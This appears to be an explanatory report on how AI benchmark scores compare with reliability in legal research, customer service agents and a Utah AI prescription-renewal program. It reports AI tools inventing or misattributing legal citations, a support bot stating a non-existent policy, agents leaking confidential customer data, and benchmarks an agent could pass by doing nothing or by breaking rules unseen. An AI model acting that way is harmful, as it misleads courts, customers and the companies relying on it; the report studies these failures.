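These tests are closer to a lawyer's job than the bar exam is. The research test, Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, has 413 questions, and attorneys wrote the yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers. According to Nagl, AI graders agreed with the majority view of three attorneys at 0.71 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64, though it is easier to agree with a majority than with another individual.

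A score based on detailed criteria may not reflect quality. Nagl describes a study called JudgmentBench, in which attorneys graded answers to 30 law firm tasks. The researchers had produced the answers at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored answers against a list of criteria. A product could therefore lead a ranking that uses such criteria even if lawyers preferred a competitor's work.

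Direct comparisons with experts can favour the models. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered 40 contract law questions and then graded a mix of human and AI answers blind. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports that the AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The study tested models as tutors answering students' legal questions, but lawyers often have to work out what legal question a client's problem raises before they can answer it.

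How capable the leading models look depends greatly on the difficulty of the test. In Vals AI's LegalBench rankings for October 2026, the top three models all scored above 88% and were within 0.3 points of one another. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a much harder benchmark covering legal work and ten other fields, on which the best model scored 12%. That score covers all eleven fields, so the result for law alone may be higher or lower.

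## Legal research tools and invented citations in court

Before citing a case, a lawyer has to check that it exists, that it supports her point and that no later decision has overruled it. American lawyers have long used the databases LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw for this. In late 2023 both companies added AI tools that answer legal questions in plain language, and told lawyers that these tools largely avoided hallucinations.

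LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, claimed that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found no published evidence for either claim. They tested three legal research tools and found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of each tool's answers. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published their study in 2025.

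### How retrieval works and how it fails

A chatbot without a database writes from what it learned in training, so it can produce a plausible name for a case that doesn't exist. Legal research tools try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, the method CORA used to answer the dermatology questions. The system searches cases and statutes, and the model writes its answer from the results, with links to the documents. This should make invented sources much less likely.

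The search can still find the wrong document, because it usually looks for similar wording and legal terms can sound alike without being related. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, and it relied on a source about "moral turpitude". When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered another judge's opinion in a real case whose plaintiff was called William Luther.

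The model may also find the right document but misread it. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court decided. In another answer, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's ruling.

A cited case may also no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI described a California precedent on car searches as valid and cited the decision that had overturned it as support. All of these links led to real cases, so a lawyer would have had to read the case to discover the mistake.

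The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models. On questions about the EU's data protection law, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20% of its answers with a keyword search and 36% with a search that compares meanings. GPT-4 did so in 31% of its answers with the keyword search and 20% with the other. A law firm therefore can't infer a product's reliability from the model it uses, even if that model does well on exams.

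### The test of three commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the test so that they couldn't later keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the court or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

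The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
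| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. It searches a library of practical guides rather than case law. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, so retrieval helped.

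The tools also had different weaknesses. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often after the search had found relevant material. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at about 350 words, which left more room for mistakes and gave lawyers more to check.

### The vendors' objections

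The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. The researchers replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the right one, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters then gave them access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as its competitor.

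Mike Dahn, who headed Westlaw's product management, responded for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used the kinds of questions customers ask. He suggested that the study included kinds of questions that Westlaw customers rarely or never ask.

Dahn has a point, since Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions and don't claim to have measured how often lawyers meet a hallucination in daily work. But unusual questions can't explain the whole difference. Westlaw's tool answered about 85 of the 202 questions accurately. Even if it failed all 52 questions that asked for simple facts or had a false premise, it was accurate on only 57% of the other 150. Those concern general doctrine, differences between courts and changes in the law, which lawyers presumably ask about often. Dahn also doesn't explain whether an answer with a poor citation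 counted as accurate, so the two sides may have defined accuracy differently.

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, defended the wording to LawNext. He said "linked" means the user can open the cited source, and that the tool marks any citation it can't validate by leaving out the link. The promise may have been true in that narrow sense, but it didn't cover whether the source supports the answer, which is what lawyers most need to know. Pfeifer also pointed out that the company had released a better version in late April 2024, as the researchers were finishing their tests.

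### Later measurements

The 2024 figures are too old to describe the tools lawyers use now. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they cover neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of newer products. Large law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions, as did lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

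The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the legal tools' average. The legal tools scored 6 points higher on sources. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not.

This is good evidence that AI can match lawyers at answering research questions. Part of the AI's lead may come from length, because the lawyers wrote shorter answers that left out some points in the reference answers. The scores also don't include a hallucination rate. An answer that misstates a case can lose the same number of marks as one that omits an exception, even though only the misstatement puts false information in front of a judge.

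The choice of products is a bigger problem. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors tend to withdraw when they score badly, the published scores are higher than those of the market as a whole. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in the results, so the study doesn't show whether their tools have improved since 2024.

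Most of these questions also have an answer that the tool can find, whereas lawyers often look for a supporting case that doesn't exist. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do in that situation, using 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citation referred to. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added the option that none was right.

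Six generative models still picked a wrong holding in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those cases. These were mostly small or cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the leading models might do better. The result resembles what happened when researchers replaced the right answers in medical exam questions. That change was artificial, but in legal research a missing answer is an everyday situation.

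Demir also reduced the errors by requiring a second model of a different kind, which returns probabilities instead of text, to agree with Gemini before the system accepted an answer. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The few extra minutes of reading are probably worthwhile for a lawyer who could face sanctions.

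### What law students gained

A tool that makes mistakes can still improve a lawyer's work if she catches enough of them. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested this in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial with 127 law students in Michigan and Minnesota. Each student completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent, a retrieval tool from the company vLex.

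Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work, an effect that earlier research on GPT-4 had not found. In five of the six tasks, Vincent also raised productivity by about 38% to 115%, and o1-preview by about 34% to 140%. Students who used o1-preview analysed problems in more depth but introduced some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent had about as many hallucinations as those without AI, which suggests that retrieval helps keep invented material out of finished work.

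In a later trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and using it at the start of a project did not weaken students' later understanding of the law, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

These are large gains, and they come from people doing realistic work rather than from models answering questions alone. But an overall quality grade, like a HealthBench score, can hide a serious failure, since a brief with better arguments and one invented case might score higher than a dull, accurate one.

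### From *Mata* to *Farris*

The first well-known court case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Two lawyers in a lawsuit against an airline submitted a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He punished them mainly for failing to admit the mistake.

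By 2026 the errors that reached appeals courts were often subtler. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), every authority in the brief was real. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges in Kentucky and was appealing the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer filed two briefs, and the judges became suspicious when they saw the first one's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

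They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The briefs also misrepresented two earlier cases. They cited *Washington* as a case in which the court had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court had overturned an increase because of how the trial judge counted the participants. The defendant had admitted to being a supervisor, so the case did not help Farris.

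The lawyer explained that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he had then worked on for six hours. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, had never used the program for an appeal and was not familiar with it. He accepted that the AI had generated the errors and that he had failed to check them.

The court refused to pay Farris's lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also appointed a new lawyer to write new briefs, which delayed the decision on Farris's sentence. The judges cited Magesh and colleagues in warning lawyers that even tools from trusted companies make mistakes. Both briefs would have passed a check that only confirmed that each cited case existed.

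*Farris* came weeks after another Sixth Circuit decision, *Whiting v. City of Athens*. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that two lawyers in that case had repeatedly attributed a sentence about frivolous lawsuits to a case about how to calculate legal fees. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for filing an unverified AI draft and then not being forthcoming about it. Courts are unsympathetic to lawyers who blame the software. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held an attorney responsible for fabricated authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief".

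In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Neither draft had gone through the usual review before it was issued.

### What the number of cases can show

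Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 19 October it had 2,203, according to Demir, and 1,264 of those dated from 2026. It grew by almost five cases a day between May and October, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

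In 933 of the 2,203 cases, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Retrieval is much less effective at preventing this error than at preventing invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should test whether a source entitles a lawyer to make the claim, not just whether it exists.

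The database can't show how risky it is to use AI, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with it. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year and 1% lead to a case in the database, then file 100,000 the next year and 0.3% do. Cases would triple, from 100 to 300, while the risk per document fell by 70%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for these errors, which would raise the count even if the errors were no more common. But many false citations must go unnoticed, and the database leaves out any that no court discussed.

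In a controlled test, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

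If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one invented case about 12% of the time at the lower rate and 49% of the time at the higher one. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Models released in 2026 may do better, but the increase after 2024 shows that higher exam scores are not enough reason to assume so.

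Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors they had planted in real briefs and other legal texts. Its overall score implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would spend much of her time on false alarms. It caught barely half of the wrong page references, partly because it couldn't access commercial databases that show page numbers.

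### Who files these documents

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which lawyers filed such documents between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 65 were solo practices and another 51 had no more than 25 lawyers, together making up 90% of the total. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

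The number of small firms on Pfefferkorn's list doesn't show that they are careless, because it is another count without a denominator. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as she notes, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer ran the same risk. They may actually run a higher risk, since a large firm can have a junior lawyer check each citation before filing. Her data can't separate these explanations. Two of the firms on her list have more than 1,000 lawyers.

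In the same data, people without a lawyer accounted for 160 US cases, more than lawyers did. They often have no access to a commercial database for checking citations. Lou and Shin worry most that a model will accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and build an argument on it. The evidence on this is mixed. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were often good at correcting false premises, but Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions they wrote by hand.

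### Why lawyers trusted the output

The explanations lawyers gave the courts show little sign that benchmark scores had led them to trust these tools. The lawyers in *Mata* had a limited research subscription that made it hard to find federal cases, and the one who used ChatGPT testified that he hadn't thought it could invent cases. Liu and colleagues list several attorneys who blamed a lack of time. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases she reviewed, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be inaccurate.

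GPT-4's bar exam score can't have led the lawyers in *Mata* to rely on ChatGPT, because they filed their brief on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI announced the score.

The evidence is weaker for later cases. None of the lawyers described here mentioned a benchmark in their explanations, but a lawyer answering a judge has to explain why he didn't check the citations and has little reason to say why he first thought well of the software. News that a model had passed the bar exam could have shaped that opinion without his remembering it. Nobody seems to have asked these lawyers whether it did.

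Vendors' claims are a more plausible influence, at least for tools made for lawyers. A lawyer who has relied on Westlaw for decades may well trust a new tool on the same website. Yet the lawyer in *Farris* cited unfamiliarity with CoCounsel and did not mention any promise about its accuracy. Westlaw's research tool has also carried a notice since its launch that it can produce inaccuracies. Promises of hallucination-free legal research also can't explain why lawyers trusted ChatGPT, which was involved in 18 of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool. At most ten of those cases involved a product from Westlaw or LexisNexis.

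Haste clearly matters, but it doesn't explain everything. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on his draft, and he could have looked up *Washington* and *Anthony* in a few minutes. One likely reason he didn't is that the draft looked finished, with real case names, proper references and quotations that sounded like a court. Physicians who saw a convincing citation for a wrong answer often gave up their own correct answer, and lawyers may be prone to the same automation bias.

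An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give three groups of lawyers the same flawed brief, telling one group about the model's bar exam score, another about the vendor's promise, and the third nothing. They could then count how many lawyers in each group opened the cited cases.

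## Customer service agents and the gap between average success and reliability

Unlike a lawyer, who can open the cases cited in a flawed AI draft before filing it, a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund usually has no good way to check the answer. The chatbot may also be an agent, which is a language model that can take actions through other software, such as canceling a booking, issuing a refund or changing a flight.

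A company with thousands of customers needs to know how often its agent succeeds and whether the agent will handle the same request the same way tomorrow, but an average score measures only how often it succeeds.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

*τ-bench*, or tau-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), is a widely used test of customer service agents, published by Sierra, a company that builds them. It simulates an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read or change the database only through a fixed set of tools, and it has to follow a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent never sees.

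In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To succeed, the agent must process the bottle's return for $54.04 and mention that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

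When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one a correct agent would have left and whether the agent's messages contain any required figures. The agent passes or fails on these checks alone, without anyone judging how it handled the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore pass after breaking a rule if the violation doesn't show in the database. For example, it could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

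GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61% of the 115 shop tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks. Without the company's policy, its shop score fell by only 4.4 points, so common sense was evidently enough for most of the tasks it completed. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because baggage and rebooking rules are harder to guess. A high score on the shop tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows a company's rules.

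### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged across tasks. The attempts stand for different customers with the same request. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

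pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in five of six attempts, there are 15 possible groups of four attempts, and five of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 for that task is therefore 5/15, or 0.33. Raising the success rate to the fourth power would give 0.48, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky run raises the result more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

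Two agents with the same average score of 90% can have different pass^8 scores, which measure how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 0.43. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has a pass^8 of 0.90.

A low pass^8 means that the company can do less about the failures, not that more customers get bad service, since both agents fail one customer in ten. The company can find the task that the second agent always fails and send those customers to a person, but testing can't reveal which of the first agent's conversations will go wrong.

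GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. It would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. GPT-4o could evidently complete some of the tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

But consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, since an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), therefore measures the two separately, along with whether agents withstand small changes and can tell when they are likely to fail. It reports that, across 15 models and two benchmarks, reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of model releases.

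### An agent that did nothing

Some of τ-bench's early scores were misleading. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it would pass 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that GPT-4o achieved.

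This agent does nothing on every attempt, so its pass^8 is also 38%, and repeating the tasks wouldn't expose it. GPT-4o's pass^8 must be lower, because pass^8 can never be higher than the average score, and GPT-4o's average was below 38%.

The problem is much smaller for the shop tasks, where doing nothing earns only 6%, so GPT-4o's 61% must reflect some real ability. Flawed benchmarks can also score agents too low. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed ways of judging success. One let an agent score 100% without solving anything, while part of another underestimated a leading agent by 28 percentage points because the websites it relied on had changed.

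Researchers have since fixed some of the benchmark's problems. A Princeton leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The others had problems such as answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights the policy said it couldn't cancel. The best agent completes 83.1% of the remaining tasks. In December 2025, researchers also removed one agent design's results from the leaderboard for the full set, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the worked examples given to the agent included tasks from the test.

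The simulated customers also make mistakes. For *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had people read 100 airline conversations, and the readers found 13 in which the customer's error made the task impossible. A perfect agent would have scored about 87% on the 100 conversations. In medicine, by contrast, simulated patients made chatbots look better than they were with real people, so simulations can make scores either too low or too high.

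### When the customer has to explain the problem

Barres and colleagues added a mock phone company in which the customer has to do part of the work, such as turning off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks but only 34% of the phone company tasks. When the researchers gave the agent a summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher. The agent often failed to guide a customer through repairs it could make itself.

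Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, found a similar weakness. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two mock companies' systems with invented records and wrote 19 kinds of task in sales and service. One company sells to consumers and the other to businesses. In the single-turn version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user reveals the details gradually, and the agent has to ask for what is missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these success rates:

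| Tasks | Whole request at once | Details revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, consumer company | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| All tasks, business company | 54.1% | 35.1% |
| Following set procedures, consumer company | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Following set procedures, business company | 83.0% | 54.5% |

The fall from 58% to 35% in the paper's summary combines the consumer company's first figure with the business company's second. For the consumer company alone, the success rate almost halved. The drop was largest for following set procedures, the skill that had seemed ready to automate in the single-turn test.

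Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations. In nine, the agent never got all the information it needed, and in one, the simulated user was at fault. Chatbots in the Oxford experiment had the same difficulty when patients left out symptoms.

The agents also gave away confidential information. When users asked for other customers' details or internal company data, no model refused more than 3% of the time. Explicitly instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to protect such data raised its refusal rate in single-turn tasks from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its success rate on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. A company that compared the two versions only on task success would have preferred the one without the instruction, even though it leaked more.

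These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do far better on the original τ-bench. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), which collects published scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026, with 91.9% on the shop tasks. Those scores may come from different test conditions, but they leave little room for improvement.

Agents still fail many tasks in harder versions of the test. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents that must find the relevant rules among a mock bank's 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, GPT-5.2 succeeded at about 25% of the bank tasks. When it received exactly the documents it needed, it still succeeded at only 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty.

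ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% by May 2026. The tasks require 9.5 tool calls on average. If every call had to be right and errors were independent, that score would correspond to about 90% accuracy per call, so even small error rates would add up quickly over a long task.

Phone calls are also difficult for AI agents. Sierra tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI with simulated callers who had accents, background noise and poor connections. The agents completed between 26% and 38% of the tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't confirm who was calling.

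### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Newer models still make occasional mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%.

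| Model | One try | Same question, four tries out of four | All four variants, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The leading models' chance of getting the same question right repeatedly is much higher than the 86%. For the top five, repeating one question four times lowers the average only from about 97% to 95.5%. Nearly all the rest of the fall comes from requiring correct answers to four different questions, because a model that gets 97% of questions right will get four in a row right only about 88% of the time.

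People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, without a calculator. If their mistakes were spread at random, they would get four in a row right about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants, so nobody knows the real figure. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates don't apply to everyday requests. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for a text chatbot that handles refunds.

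The results for low effort may matter more to a company that runs a chatbot, because customer service favours quick, cheap replies. Developers can set how long a model reasons before it answers. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on a single try was only 3 points lower, but its score for the full set of sixteen answers was 18 points lower. A company that tested the model at high effort and deployed it at low effort would get a less reliable product than it tested.

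### Two chatbots that misstated a policy

Benchmarks can't show what happens when a company deploys a customer service chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered an answer that the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to the page it linked to, the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

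Air Canada refused the refund, arguing that Moffatt could have read the correct page and that the airline wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The chatbot is not known to have been a language model, although people often describe the case as an AI hallucination. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of system it was, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release. A scripted chatbot with a badly written reply could have made the same mistake. The airline cited no test of the chatbot's accuracy in its defence, so the case provides little evidence about whether a good score would have predicted the error.

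Cursor, a code editor with AI features, had a clearer failure in April 2025. Some users found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI bot that signed its reply "Sam" answered that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and several users announced that they were cancelling before the company corrected the answer, as Ars Technica reported that month.

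Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and said that a change meant to improve login security might have caused the problem. The company promised to label AI replies to support emails. Public accounts of the incident don't mention any accuracy figure or test that the company had relied on when it introduced the bot.

τ-bench would not necessarily have caught either mistake. Neither chatbot needed to change a customer's record to cause harm. An agent that leaves the database correct and states any required figures passes, even if it also invents a rule. Rabanser and colleagues mention another error of this kind, by a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A test for these errors would have to compare each statement about a policy with the policy itself.

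### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had better evidence than a benchmark score, because it measured its assistant with real customers. In a February 2024 press release, it announced that the assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by the company's estimate, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and people resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

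Klarna's comparison with human agents may not have been fair, because the company didn't say it had assigned customers at random. If the assistant took the simple questions and people took the rest, it would have been faster even if it was no better than people at either kind. Average satisfaction can also stay level while a small group with complicated problems gets much worse service.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. He said it had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept using the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents. The original claim about how much work the assistant could handle therefore held up better than the claim that service would be just as good.

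Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on a narrower measure, call volume. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

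In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business needs and that the jobs were not redundant. The bot may still have worked as the bank described. If it handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by 3,000, the staff would still have had more to do. A count of calls that never reach a person also includes calls from customers who gave up or had to call again, so it is a poor measure of how many problems the bot solved.

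### A measured gain with people in charge

The best evidence of success comes from a system that advised human agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. An assistant built on an OpenAI language model suggested replies during text chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

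Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better. Customers were more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often. The company didn't assign the tool at random to most agents, but its gradual introduction makes this a much stronger comparison than Klarna's figures for one month.

An average is also a better measure here than it would be for an AI agent working alone, because a person could reject a bad suggestion before the customer saw it. That safeguard may not have worked equally well for everyone, since the most experienced and skilled human agents gained only a little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

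## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the evidence that regulators require

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. At first a doctor approves each renewal, but if the early results are good, the system will work without that approval. Dropping the doctor's approval would remove the kind of check that customer support agents provided in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, where they could reject an AI's suggestion before a customer saw it. State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so Utah used its "regulatory sandbox", a program that temporarily waives rules to let a company test a technology.

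Doctronic's main evidence, which it reported to the state, was that its AI's treatment plans had agreed with clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. But the cases came from urgent care, where most patients have a new complaint, and a plan can agree with a clinician's and still be wrong.

### What the system may do

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. Both sides signed it in October 2025. The AI system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

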